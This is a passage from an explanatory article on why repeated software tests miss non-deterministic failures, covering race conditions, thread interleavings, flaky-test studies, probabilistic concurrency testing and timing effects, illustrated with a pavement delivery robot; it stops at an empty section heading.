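# Non-determinism in real operating environments and why ordinary software tests fail to capture it

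## What a software test assumes and what varies in operation

A software test runs a program under chosen conditions and compares its behaviour with the intended behaviour. This is simplest when the program is deterministic. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008), a survey of how computer scientists represent time, defines a system as deterministic when its current state and input allow only one possible next state. For example, pressing a light button while the light is off always turns the light on. A non-deterministic system can behave differently given the same recorded starting state and inputs, because chance or an unrecorded variable affects the result.

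The operating environment of a piece of software is everything it depends on or encounters in use, including the processor, operating system, networks, sensors, physical surroundings and users. Much of this varies in operation but stays fixed in a test laboratory. For example, a delivery robot that carries groceries along city pavements at walking pace may pass thousands of tests every night and still bump into a shopping trolley in its first wet week, even if its developers were careful.

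### The parts of a test

The IEEE and ISO definitions of a test case are nearly the same. The IEEE definition, reproduced in SEBoK's *Test Cases (glossary)* (2025), lists inputs, execution conditions and expected results. The ISO 29119 version, given in imbus' glossary for professional testers, *The software testing technical terms*, includes the test environment and existing data among the preconditions. Both definitions would allow a tester to record the processor's temperature and every other program running on the machine. Hardly anyone does, and most of the difficulties described below come from the conditions testers leave out.

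*Testing in a Non-Deterministic World*, a 2016 talk by Firesmith and Binder (Software Engineering Institute, Carnegie Mellon University), describes a test as having preconditions and inputs on one side of the system under test (the software or machine being tested) and outputs and postconditions on the other. For the robot, the precondition might be that it stands at a kerb with its map loaded. The input is a stored laser scan with a person two metres ahead, and the system under test is the module that plans motion. The test passes if the module outputs a stop command within 200 milliseconds and ends in its "stopped" mode. This rule is the test oracle, the reference used to decide whether observed behaviour counts as a pass. Oracles can be hard to find, and without an automated one, a person has to judge every result. Barr, Harman and colleagues survey ways to automate the oracle in *The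 Oracle Problem in Software Testing*.

To run such a test, a tester needs controllability, the ability to set up the preconditions and create the inputs, and observability, the ability to check the results. According to Firesmith and Binder, many developers assume that they have control, that the system behaves deterministically, that the oracle gives a single right outcome, and that the same test will therefore always give the same result. Where these assumptions fail, the resulting bugs are rare, intermittent and hard to reproduce or diagnose.

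Let *s* be the state that the tester records, *x* the recorded inputs and *y* the behaviour. A repeatable test assumes that *y = f(s, x)*. A closer model of a real machine is *y = f(s, x, u)*, where *u* is every unrecorded factor that affects the behaviour. Running the test a thousand times repeats *s* and *x* exactly, while *u* takes whatever values the test machine happens to produce. If the test machine never produces the value of *u* that makes the robot fail, the thousand passes provide no information about that failure.

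### From the processor to the pavement

What *u* includes depends on which level of the machine one examines. At the lowest level, the robot's computer has several processor cores that share a cache, a small store of fast memory. When the camera software on one core fills the cache, it pushes out data that the motion planner on another core was about to use. The planner then has to wait for slower main memory, so it computes the same answer later. Firesmith and Binder list this kind of interference among the defects specific to multicore machines, along with excessive jitter (variation in how long a computation takes).

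The operating system divides the cores among threads, the parts of a program that run concurrently, and switches between them at moments that depend on what else the computer is doing. An interleaving is one particular order of the threads' steps. Suppose a thread stores an obstacle's position as two numbers, first the distance ahead and then the distance to the side. If the operating system switches to the planner between the two writes, the planner reads the new distance ahead with the old distance to the side and steers around an obstacle that is not there. This is a race condition, which means that the result depends on an order or timing that the program does not control. The number of possible interleavings grows so quickly with program length that a test suite can usually try only a few.

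A robot's software often consists of several programs that send each other messages, and delivery takes longer when the network or the computer is busy. Suppose the planner runs every 100 milliseconds and acts on the newest obstacle report. If a report arrives 102 milliseconds after a cycle starts instead of 98, the planner uses it one cycle later, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 15 centimetres before it brakes. Differences between clocks also cause errors. If the camera's clock runs 50 milliseconds behind the laser scanner's, software that matches their readings by time stamp will misplace a cyclist moving at 5 metres per second by a quarter of a metre, and the error changes as the clocks drift.

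Sensors rarely return the same reading twice, and small changes in a reading can cause large changes in the software's response. In *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point to perception software that misses objects after slight haze or defocus. They warn that a system may detect a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian in another, even when a human can't tell the images apart.

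Ground conditions also vary. Wet leaves make the wheels slip, so counting wheel turns overestimates the distance travelled, and the stopping distance grows. People walk round the robot, stop to film it, or put a bag down in front of it. Their choices depend partly on how the robot moves, so a few milliseconds of jitter in its computer can change which way a passer-by steps, and with that every later input. Services run by other organisations can change as well. For example, a map server may respond slowly at lunchtime, or respond promptly with a map that someone edited overnight.

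### Firesmith and Binder's classification

Firesmith and Binder classify non-determinism along four dimensions. It may be actual or only apparent. Its source may be natural (inherent in reality), emergent, concurrent, or exceptional (system behaviour during faults and failures). Its location may be the preconditions, the inputs or the system's responses. Its cause may be a lack of controllability or a lack of visibility (hidden variables).

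Under this scheme, the half-written obstacle position is concurrent non-determinism in the system's response, and a developer who logs only finished positions lacks the visibility to find it. Rain is natural non-determinism in the preconditions. Two robots that meet on a narrow pavement and keep giving way to each other show emergent behaviour, because neither robot's program specifies this repeated pattern. A loose sensor cable is exceptional. These categories overlap. The talk's diagram of sources, which runs from multicore hardware out to users and attackers, marks every source as both concurrent and exceptional, and only some as natural too. The scheme is probably best read as a checklist for planning tests.

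Location is the most useful of the four because a tester can act on it. If preconditions vary, the tester needs to control the set-up better, and if inputs vary, the tester needs to try a wider range of them. If responses vary, the tester needs an oracle that accepts a set of outcomes instead of a single value. Firesmith and Binder warn that such an oracle can become as complex as the system it checks.

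### Determinism as a property of the model

The division into actual and apparent non-determinism assumes that a physical machine either is or is not deterministic. Edward A. Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, considers this assumption confused. He argues in *Determinism* (2021) that determinism is a property of models, never of physical systems, and that whether a model is deterministic depends on how one defines its inputs, behaviour and observer.

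Lee had made the point in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), an article about machines in which computers and physical processes control each other. His example is a single-threaded C program. Some of its data may exist before it starts, and some may arrive while it runs, in which case the arrival time can change what the program does. Lee writes that if the arrival time counts as part of the input, even this simple program may be a non-deterministic model of the computer, and that the modelling framework has to specify whether it does before it makes sense to ask if the program is deterministic. The same question applies to the robot's planner. The arrival times of obstacle reports stay in *u* if a test records only what the reports contained, and move into *x* if the test also records and reproduces those times.

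Lee (2016) observes in *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon* that correct execution in C, as in all other widely used languages, does not depend on how long anything takes. The program alone is deterministic, and so are the differential equations that describe a robot's motion. Their combination is non-deterministic because the motion depends on when the motor command arrives, which the program's definition does not specify. Lee's 2015 article notes that digital circuits repeat the same logical function billions of times a second, flawlessly, for years, so he does not attribute the non-determinism to the hardware.

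*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) models two planets both deterministically and with probabilities built up from repeated observations of their positions. According to the paper, a modeller can choose either approach at that scale, but only probabilistic models apply at the quantum scale, where chance is inherent. Lee argues that quantum physics can be interpreted as deterministic and that Newton's mechanics admits non-determinism. His Newtonian example resembles a race condition. Two billiard balls of unequal mass roll towards a stationary third from opposite sides. If one strikes first, Newton's laws give a single outcome. If both strike at the same instant, more than one outcome satisfies the laws, and the limit as the gap between the strikes shrinks to zero depends on which ball strikes first.

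A tester doesn't need to know whether variation comes from a hidden variable or true randomness, since both have the same effect on a test that controls neither. The source does affect the remedy. If non-determinism arises because a model omits arrival times, engineers can try to add them. Lee argues in the forthcoming book *Deterministic Concurrency* that modelling choices produce non-determinism and that concurrency does not make it inevitable, according to *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026). In *Toward a Lingua Franca for Deterministic Concurrent Systems*, Lohstroh, Menard and colleagues (2021) make the narrower claim that programs built from message-passing components admit non-determinism, and become harder to test rigorously, unless something constrains the interactions.

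Lee's talk describes one such constraint, a design called Ptides. Each sensor reading carries a time stamp *T*, and the component that receives it waits to process it until its own clock passes *T + C + L + E*, where *C* is an upper bound on the computing time before the message leaves, *L* on the network delay and *E* on the difference between clocks. By then no reading with an earlier time stamp can still be on its way, so the component handles events in time-stamp order even if the network delivers them in a different order. This order is guaranteed only while the bounds hold. If one is exceeded, an event may arrive out of order, and the software can treat that as a fault.

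None of this applies to the pedestrians. Lee acknowledges that non-deterministic models are the only reasonable option where unknowable human behaviour is central. He adds that even deterministic systems can be unpredictable. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but nobody can usefully forecast its position.

### Random algorithms, varying platforms and an open world

Engineers use "non-deterministic" for different situations that need different treatment. One is randomness inside the algorithm. For example, a randomised path planner generates candidate routes at random and keeps a good one, so it can choose different routes from identical data. Developers can remove this variation by fixing the seed, the number from which a pseudo-random generator computes all its draws.

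Fixing a random seed does not control the variation that comes from the platform's caches, schedulers and networks. If two threads draw from one generator, scheduling determines which thread gets which number, so the route can change even when the seed is fixed.

Open-world inputs are a separate source of variation, even when the software is deterministic. A planner with no randomness, on a computer that runs it identically every time, would still behave differently on Monday and Tuesday because different people were on the pavement. It looks non-deterministic only if the test plan treats different inputs as the same case. For example, "pedestrian crosses from the left" fits thousands of different crossings.

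Engineers can roughly tell these cases apart by recording all the sensor data from one trip and playing it back to the software several times. If the results vary until someone fixes the random seed, the variation came from the algorithm. If they still vary with the seed fixed, it came from the platform. If they never vary, the difference between Monday and Tuesday probably came from the street, although playback also changes timing and so can miss some platform effects.

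When an algorithm uses randomness, a passed test may not show that the system behaved safely. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that a vehicle may avoid a pedestrian because it detected her and steered around her, or because a random planner happened to pick a path that missed her. An oracle that checks only for collisions passes the vehicle either way. They think a credible safety argument will probably have to establish that the vehicle passed each type of test through safe operation rather than luck. Varying the test cases at random helps only if the variation covers everything relevant. For example, new traffic geometries probably do little to expose a perception system that has in effect memorised the look of the test's pedestrians.

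### Why engineers keep variation out of tests

Developers deliberately remove as much variation as they can from ordinary tests. A unit test runs one small piece of code by itself. A mock, a stand-in with scripted replies, replaces the map server or the laser scanner. Developers fix the random seeds, and every run starts from the same stored set-up on a clean test machine with little else running.

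Deterministic behaviour makes software much easier to test and debug. The AI Alliance notes in its guidance for software developers that if a function always returns the same value for the same input, a developer can write a test that fails only when there is a regression, a change that breaks something that used to work. If the failure is repeatable, she can add a line of logging, run the test again and narrow the search each time. But if it appears only once in 500 runs, she cannot easily tell whether her repair worked or the failure just didn't recur. Firesmith and Binder note that agile development, in which teams merge and retest their changes continually, is feasible only with automated tests that assume deterministic behaviour. They recommend automating unit and integration tests in particular, because these are more likely to be deterministic.

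Each of these measures also takes something out of view. For the robot, the exchange looks roughly like this:

| Source of variation | Usual replacement in a test | What the replacement can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cache and thread scheduling | A lightly loaded machine | Slow cycles and rare interleavings under load |
| Message delivery | Direct calls or a mock | Late, lost and reordered messages |
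| Clocks | One simulated clock | Drift between computers |
| Sensors | Stored recordings | Dirt, haze or defocus absent from the recordings |
| Floor and weather | A dry floor or a fixed friction value | Wheel slip and longer stopping distances |
| People | Scripted figures | Reactions to the robot's own movements |
| External services | A mock with prompt replies | Slow answers and changed data |

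Programmers have nicknames for bugs according to how they behave under such conditions. A Bohrbug, after Niels Bohr's simple model of the atom, shows itself every time under the same well-defined conditions. A Mandelbug, after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, has causes so tangled that its failures seem to come and go at random. The fault may act long before anything visible goes wrong, or its effect may depend on the operating system, the hardware or other programs. A Heisenbug, after Werner Heisenberg, changes or vanishes when someone investigates it, as when a debugger slows one thread and the race condition stops occurring. (Some writers use "Heisenbug" for any failure that is hard to reproduce.)

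Grottke, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Recovery from Software Failures Caused by Mandelbugs*, call testing effective against Bohrbugs but considerably less suitable for Mandelbugs. The table suggests that this is because test engineers have often removed the conditions that trigger a Mandelbug. Such a bug may be fully deterministic in a model with enough detail, in which case its behavior would be what Firesmith and Binder call apparent non-determinism.

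When the test setup does not remove all variation, the result can be a flaky test, one that can pass or fail on repeated runs with no change to the test or to the system under test. The fault may be in the test, which might wait two seconds for a reply that takes three on a busy machine, or in the robot's software, which might contain a race condition. A team that reruns the test until it passes loses little if the test is at fault, but if the software is at fault, the team discards what may be its only evidence of the bug.

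### Stating the conditions of use

To choose tests, developers need some account of what the system will meet. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, treat the exact inputs to a working program as random draws, some more frequent than others. The list of inputs with their relative frequencies is the operational profile, and they advise testers to select test cases in proportion to it. If one in twenty crossings happens in the rain, one in twenty test crossings should too. They recommend sampling because exhaustive testing is infeasible for all but trivial programs, and because an input that works may differ by a single bit from one that fails. A profile of commands and street scenes still leaves processor load and message delay in *u*, unless someone measures those too.

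For automated vehicles, engineers also state an operational design domain, the operating conditions for which they designed the system. The definition in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), taken from the vehicle standard SAE J3016, includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. In examples from ASAM, a standards association for the car industry, a low-speed shuttle's domain may be urban areas with predefined routes, including pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system's may be a four-lane divided road in dry weather only. The domain sets the limits and an operational profile adds how often each condition occurs, so heavy rain can be within the domain but rare. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, developers should also show that the vehicle detects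 when the conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. The robot therefore needs to detect when the pavement has become too slippery, using sensors that the same rain may have degraded.

These descriptions feed into a safety case, which the UK MOD's *Safety Case* entry, from a British defence standard, defines as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The evidence usually includes passed tests, but those are evidence about the environment in which they ran. Before anyone can calculate how much statistical confidence the tests give, someone has to argue that the results also apply on the pavement. For example, they have to argue that the timing on the test machine covered the range that the robot's own computer will show on a hot afternoon with every sensor switched on.

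## Theory: how timing and order hide failures from repeated runs

A race condition needs very little code. Suppose the delivery robot has one thread that finds obstacles in camera images and another that finds them in laser scans, and each adds one to a shared counter when it finds something new. The addition is a single line in the source code, but the processor typically carries it out in three steps: it reads the counter from memory, adds one, and writes the result back. If the counter stands at 4 and both threads find an obstacle at nearly the same moment, the steps can fall in this order:

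| Step | Camera thread | Laser thread | Counter in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 4 | | 4 |
| 2 | | reads 4 | 4 |
| 3 | adds one, holds 5 | | 4 |
| 4 | | adds one, holds 5 | 4 |
| 5 | writes 5 | | 5 |
| 6 | | writes 5 | 5 |

The robot has found two new obstacles, but the counter has gone up by only one. Programmers call this a lost update. Nothing crashes and no error message appears. A lock would prevent the lost update by making one thread wait until the other has finished all three steps.

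Three steps in each of two threads can interleave in 20 ways, and only the two in which one thread finishes before the other starts give the right answer, 6. A tester who ran the program would still see the right answer almost every time, because the 20 orders are not equally likely on a real computer. If the three steps take 5 nanoseconds, and each thread finds one obstacle at a random moment in every 100-millisecond camera frame, the threads overlap in about one frame in ten million. A robot running continuously would lose an update about once every 12 days, and a fleet of 1,000 would lose one roughly every 17 minutes.

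### Counting orders and counting runs

Longer programs have far more interleavings. If two threads take *m* steps each, choosing which of the 2*m* positions go to the first thread determines the whole order, so there are C(2*m*, *m*) = (2*m*)!/(*m*!)² interleavings. For *m* = 10 that is 184,756. For *m* = 20 it is about 138 billion, and a machine that tried a thousand per second would need more than four years to try them all.

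Real programs are much larger than this. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) notes that realistic programs have tens of threads and execute millions of instructions. It puts the number of possible orders at roughly *n*^*k* for *n* threads that execute *k* instructions in total. If only one of those orders failed, and nobody knew which, no random method of choosing an order could guarantee more than a 1/*n*^*k* chance of finding it.

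Since testers can't try every order, they usually repeat the test. Let *p* be the probability that a single run fails. If the runs are independent, all *N* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* = 0.01, ten runs all pass about 90% of the time, and 300 runs all pass about 5% of the time. For small *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. The lost update above would require 30 million camera frames, or about five weeks of continuous running on one robot.

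### Why reruns on one machine resemble each other

The formula holds only if *p* stays the same and runs are independent. An idle test machine probably meets neither condition in a useful way. It starts each run with similar cache contents and the same few background programs, so the threads tend to reach the shared counter with similar spacing. A thousand reruns may then cover only a few of the orders in which the threads could reach it.

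Suppose a failure occurs whenever another program is filling the shared cache, and only then, and that this happens 1% of the time in service. The average *p* in service is 0.01, so the formula gives a 95% chance of detection in 300 runs. But if a tester picks one moment at random and does all 300 runs under the conditions at that moment, the chance of seeing the failure is only 1%. On a machine that is always idle, it is zero. This case is extreme, but the same effect occurs whenever *p* varies with conditions and each batch of runs shares one condition. Because the curve 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* flattens as *p* rises, the true chance of detection is then never higher than the formula gives for the average *p*, and it is often much lower.

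Stress testing runs a program many times under heavy load to vary its timing. Burckhardt and colleagues stress tested six programs with known bugs, running each a million times and making what they describe as an honest effort to tune the load. In three of the six, the bug never appeared. One of these three was a queue from which idle threads take work. The researchers marked twenty events in its code and recorded which pairs of events the runs exercised. Stress testing covered at most 20% of the 168 possible pairs and found no new ones after 8,192 runs.

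The same thing can happen between separate programs. *SysPro* (Zaman, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in version 6.9 of the Linux core utilities. The command that moves a file deleted the old target before renaming the new file into its place, so a program that tried to open the target between those two actions found no file. A tester can repeat the same command on the same files and never see this, because the command does not determine when the other program tries to open the target. Zaman and colleagues took the names of the two actions from the bug report, found them in the source code and forced the other program's access to fall between them, which reproduced the bug in a single run.

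Testers can also search for conditions that raise *p*. *Black-Box Bug-Amplification for Multithreaded Software* (Weiss, Amram and colleagues, 2025) treats the probability of failure as a function of workload and timing settings, estimates it from repeated trials, and uses a statistical model to choose the next settings to try. On 17 simulated bugs, this method often made failures ten times as frequent as random sampling did. The researchers ran the simulation in virtual time and tuned each bug to be rare by default, so real programs may not show the same gain. The experiment does show that *p* depends on the conditions as well as the program, so a value measured on one machine can't be assumed to hold on another.

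### How few steps a bug needs

The number of interleavings overstates the difficulty of testing, because a great many of them contain the same failure. The update is lost whenever each thread reads the counter before the other has written to it, regardless of the order of the program's other steps.

There is good evidence that many real bugs are like this. Lu, Park and colleagues (2008), in *Learning from Mistakes*, studied 105 concurrency bugs from four large programs (MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice). Of these, 31 were deadlocks, in which a thread waits for something that will never become available. For each bug, they worked out the smallest set of memory accesses (or lock operations, for deadlocks) whose order guarantees the failure. Four or fewer were enough for 92% of the bugs, and 101 of the 105 involved no more than two threads, even though the server programs can run hundreds.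 One MySQL bug depends on the order of only three accesses. A thread checks that a pointer holds an address and then uses it, and the server crashes if another thread clears the pointer in between.

Testing the orders of small groups of steps, instead of every complete interleaving, replaces an exponential problem with a polynomial one. Two threads with 500 steps each have more than 10^299 interleavings. The same 1,000 steps contain about 41 billion groups of four, which is still a lot, but a single run exercises one order for every group. Lu and colleagues also use their finding to explain why heavy load sometimes exposes a bug that needs only two threads. Load makes the operating system switch between threads more often, so the two that matter are more likely to run in the failing order.

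The sample may make concurrency bugs look simpler than they are. Lu and colleagues selected reports with a clear explanation of the cause and a fix, and they acknowledge that users under-report these bugs because the failures are hard to repeat. A bug that needed ten accesses in a particular order across five threads would be among the least likely to reach such a sample. They argue that unreported and unfixed bugs are probably less important than those they studied. That seems reasonable for an office program, but less so for a machine that can injure someone the first time a rare failure occurs.

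*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding about threads. It analysed 200 bugs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and found that one or two threads were enough to trigger 98.5% of them. However, 27.5% also needed a specific interrupt, a signal from a device that makes the processor break off its current work. And 45% could not occur in the virtual machines of Syzbot, the leading continuous testing service for the kernel, because they depended on hardware that those machines lack. For these bugs *p* is zero in that test environment, however short the failing order is. Concurrency bugs also stayed in the kernel for 1,258 days on average, compared with 765 for kernel bugs in general.

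### A scheduler with a guaranteed chance of success

If most bugs need only a few ordered steps, a tester can target those steps instead of waiting for the machine to produce them. Burckhardt and colleagues designed a method for this called probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT). They define a bug's depth *d* as the minimum number of ordering constraints needed to trigger it. A bug in which one thread uses an object before another has created it typically has depth 1, because the only constraint is that the use comes before the creation. The MySQL pointer crash has depth 2, because the pointer must be cleared after the check and before the use. The lost update also has depth 2.

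PCT takes over the job of deciding which thread runs. It gives each of the *n* threads a random priority, and at every step it runs the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something. Before the run starts, it also picks *d* − 1 steps at random from the *k* steps of the program. When the run reaches one of these, the current thread drops to a priority below all the initial ones. It makes no other random choices. Burckhardt and colleagues prove that each run then finds a bug of depth *d* with probability of at least

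1/(*n*·*k*^(*d*−1)).

The pointer crash shows where the terms come from. The thread that clears the pointer must wait until the other thread has checked it. It is sure to wait if it starts with the lowest priority, which has probability 1/*n*. The checking thread must then lose its priority between the check and the use, and PCT picks that step with probability 1/*k*. The two choices are independent, so the probability of both is 1/(*n*·*k*). Every further constraint requires another priority change at the right step, which divides the probability by *k* again.

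The method works because it uses so little randomness. Suppose a bug appears only if one thread completes 22 steps before another starts. A scheduler that flips a coin at every step to choose between them has to pick the first thread 22 times in a row, which happens about once in 4.2 million runs. PCT finds this bug in half of its runs, because it only has to put the two threads in the right order once. The gap is smaller on real bugs. *REINS* (2026) compared the two approaches on 52 buggy programs. PCT set to depth 3 found the bug in 44, and a scheduler that picked a random thread at each step found it in 35.

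Burckhardt and colleagues used PCT to test one component of Dryad, a Microsoft system for spreading computations over many machines. The component had 5 threads, 9,631 synchronisation operations (steps through which threads can affect each other, which PCT can count in place of all instructions) and a known bug of depth 2. PCT's guaranteed probability of finding the bug is 1/(5 × 9,631), or about 1 in 48,000 per run, so a tester might need 144,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding it. Over a million runs, PCT found the bug in about one run in six (0.164), and at that rate 17 runs are enough for the same chance. PCT beat its guarantee by so much partly because a bug can often be triggered in several ways, and partly because the tool skips stretches of the run where a priority change would make no difference. For a bug of depth 3 in a program of this size, the guarantee would fall to about 1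 in 464 million, so the guarantee is useful in practice only for shallow bugs.

The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- The tester already has an input that can trigger the bug. Burckhardt and colleagues leave the search for such inputs open.
- The scheduler controls every thread and runs one at a time. Device interrupts and messages from other computers are outside its control, although Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*, pursue similar guarantees for distributed systems.
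- The values of *n* and *k* are at least as large as the true ones. Tools usually estimate *k* by counting the events in a trial run, as *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025) explains. If the estimate is too low, PCT can't place a priority change near the end of the run.
- An assertion, a crash or some other oracle reveals the failure when it happens.

Burckhardt and colleagues had to modify the method slightly. Some programs contain loops in which a thread keeps checking whether another has finished, and if the checking thread has the higher priority, the program hangs. Their tool therefore occasionally lowers the priority of such threads. In one program, this brought the measured probability to 0.4916, just under the guaranteed 0.5.

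Another problem is that PCT's proof treats a run as a single sequence of steps, but on some processors one core's writes can become visible to other cores late or in a different order. Gong and colleagues describe a kernel bug of this kind on PowerPC, where two cores each read an out-of-date value, so neither resets a watchdog timer that needs resetting. No interleaving of the program's steps as written would produce that result. According to *Dynamic Robustness Verification Against Weak Memory (Extended Version)* (2025), researchers have since proposed a different measure of depth for such cases, which counts how often one thread has to read a value that another thread wrote.

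Even when every assumption holds, the bound describes only how easily PCT finds a bug and can't be used to predict how often the bug will occur in use. A failure that appears in one PCT run in six could occur once in a billion runs in use, or once an hour.

### The probe effect

To find out why a run failed, a developer usually adds code to the program, such as a line that writes to a log. The added code takes time to run and can change the order of events. Engineers call this the probe effect, and it explains many of the Heisenbugs described earlier. Weiss and colleagues warn that even lightweight measuring code can hide or expose a concurrency bug.

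The shared counter shows both effects. Suppose the camera thread reads the counter at time 0 and writes it 1 microsecond later, and the laser thread reads it at 0.5 microseconds. The laser thread gets the old value, and an update is lost. If the developer adds a log message that delays the start of the laser thread by 5 microseconds, the laser thread reads the counter after the camera thread has finished, and the bug disappears. Suppose instead that the laser thread originally read the counter at 1.5 microseconds, which is safe. If the developer puts the log message between the camera thread's read and its write, the write moves to 6 microseconds, and a program that worked starts to lose updates.

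One way around this is to control the order directly instead of leaving it to timing. *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* (Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2008) describes CHESS, a tool that controls thread scheduling and searches through the possible orders. Probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT) repeats the same order when given the same random seed and the same inputs.

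This doesn't help with bugs that depend on elapsed time. Lu and colleagues describe a version of MySQL with a monitor that shut down the server if any thread waited too long for a lock, on the assumption that the server had hung. Under heavy load, with 2,048 worker threads, ordinary waits exceeded the limit and the server kept crashing. The PCT prototype slows a program by a factor of two or three, so on software with time limits like this one it could cause failures that would not occur in normal runs. It could also hide failures that occur only at full speed.

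### Sums that depend on the order of addition

Locks prevent lost updates, but a program's result can still depend on the order of those updates. Suppose three threads compute parts of a route's cost, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and each adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. A lock protects the total, so all three additions take effect.

Computers usually store such numbers in 64-bit floating-point form, which keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds after each addition. The result depends on which numbers the computer adds first:

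- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
- (0.2 + 0.3) + 0.1 = 0.6

The difference is negligible for most purposes. But if the planner accepts any route with a cost of 0.6 or less, it accepts this route when the threads finish in one order and rejects it in the other. The robot may then turn left on one run and right on the next, even though the sensor data is identical and the locking is correct. Developers can avoid this by always adding the parts in the same order, but fast threads then have to wait for slow ones.

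### Small delays in a feedback loop

A moving machine can enlarge such differences because its actions change what it senses next. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 0.3 metres in 10 milliseconds. Suppose that delay leaves the car 0.3 metres from where it should be, and each cycle of the control loop multiplies the error by a factor *a*. After *j* cycles the error is 0.3 × *a*^*j* metres. A controller that corrects half the error in each cycle has *a* = 0.5, and after ten cycles the error is about 0.3 millimetres. A badly tuned controller might have *a* = −1.2. The car then swings from one side of its target to the other, and after ten cycles the error is nearly 1.9 metres.

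Engineers design controllers to keep *a* between −1 and 1, so the effects of most small delays fade. But a well-tuned controller won't remove a difference that has already changed a decision. Suppose the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. As it approaches a traffic light that has just turned amber, its planner chooses to brake if there is room to stop before the line and to continue otherwise. In one run the planner makes this choice 75.2 metres from the line, and the car brakes and stops 20 centimetres short of it. In another run the planner makes the choice 10 milliseconds later, at 74.9 metres, and the car drives through the junction. Five seconds after the decision, the car's positions in the two runs are about 75 metres apart.

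From then on, the runs have little in common. The first car's sensors show pedestrians crossing in front of it, while the second car is approaching the next junction. A tester who replays the first car's sensor recording may see the software decide to drive on, but the recording still shows the view from a car that is braking. To find out what would have happened next, the tester needs a simulator or a real road, where the car's movements determine what its sensors receive.

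## Experiments on ordinary test suites and on tools that vary thread order

Most of the evidence on how often repeated runs of a test give different results comes from regression testing, in which developers rerun a suite of tests after every change to check that existing features still work. They normally take a new failure as a sign that the latest change broke something, but they may be wrong if the test is flaky, meaning that it can pass or fail on the same code.

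In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), Luo, Hariri and colleagues made the first extensive study of what causes flaky tests. They searched the change records of the Apache Software Foundation's projects for "intermit" and "flak", found 486 changes that probably fixed a flaky test, and inspected 201 of them from 51 projects. They identified the cause in 161. In 74 of these, the test started something in the background, such as a server, and did not wait properly for it to be ready. In 32, threads interfered with each other in some other way, and in 19 the result depended on the order in which the tests ran. Most of the rest involved the network, the system clock, random numbers, or files and memory that a program had failed to release.

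One of the tests, from the database HBase, started a server, slept for two seconds and then checked that the server was online, so it failed whenever the server took longer. The developers replaced the sleep with a wait that ends as soon as the server responds, and set a limit of 180 seconds on the whole test. In 20 of the 74 cases, teams instead added or lengthened a fixed sleep, which made the failure rarer without removing it.

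According to Luo and colleagues, 126 of the 161 tests were flaky when first written, and developers took 388 days on average to fix a flaky test. The sample contains only tests that developers noticed, fixed and described with one of two words, so it probably under-represents failures too rare to prompt a fix.

### How the count grows with reruns

The largest set of reruns comes from FlakeFlagger, a 2021 tool that predicts which tests are flaky. To evaluate it, Alshammari and colleagues ran the test suites of 24 open-source Java projects 10,000 times each, which took more than five years of computing time. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) counts 810 tests that both passed and failed in those runs, and warns that even 10,000 runs may have missed tests that fail very rarely.

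In *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns* (2020), Lam, Winter and colleagues ran suites 4,000 times and found 107 flaky tests in 26 modules (parts of a project with their own test suite). Twelve of the modules had exactly one flaky test. Of these 12 tests, two failed in about 11% of runs, four in between 0.8% and 3%, four in about 0.1%, and two in less than 0.1%.

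These rates show how the count should grow. If test *i* fails with probability *pᵢ* in each run, the expected number of flaky tests found after *N* runs is the sum of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*N* over all the tests. Setting the two lowest rates at 1 in 4,000, the smallest that the experiment could record, gives:

| Runs of the suite | Expected number of the 12 flaky tests found |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 5.7 |
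| 1,000 | 9.0 |
| 4,000 | 11.2 |

Up to 1,000 runs, each tenfold increase in runs finds three or four more tests. The count then levels off, but only because the list is limited to tests that failed at least once in 4,000 runs. A test that fails once in 100,000 runs would probably not be on it.

The calculation also assumes that each test has a fixed failure rate and that runs are independent. Lam and colleagues found that neither assumption holds in general. Two tests in a project called luwak failed in less than 1% of suite runs, but failed 58.6% and 68.2% of the time when run alone. Another 57 of the 107 tests failed in suite runs but never failed alone, although the researchers ran each one alone 4,000 times.

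They traced one of these differences to Java's just-in-time compiler, which translates heavily used code into faster machine code while the program runs. A test in a project called riptide starts a server and must finish within 1.5 seconds. If earlier tests have already triggered the compiler, the server starts faster and the test takes about one second. Otherwise, it takes about 1.5 seconds and often fails. The test failed in 39.1% of runs by itself and in 10.9% of suite runs, and its failure rate varied from 0% to 20.1% depending on the order of the other tests.

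In one order, the test failed seven times in a row. Even at a failure rate of 20.1%, seven independent failures in a row would follow a given starting point only about once in 75,000 tries, so consecutive runs almost certainly shared a condition that affected the result. Lam and colleagues advise developers to run many test orders a few times each instead of running a few orders many times.

### Failures that occur together

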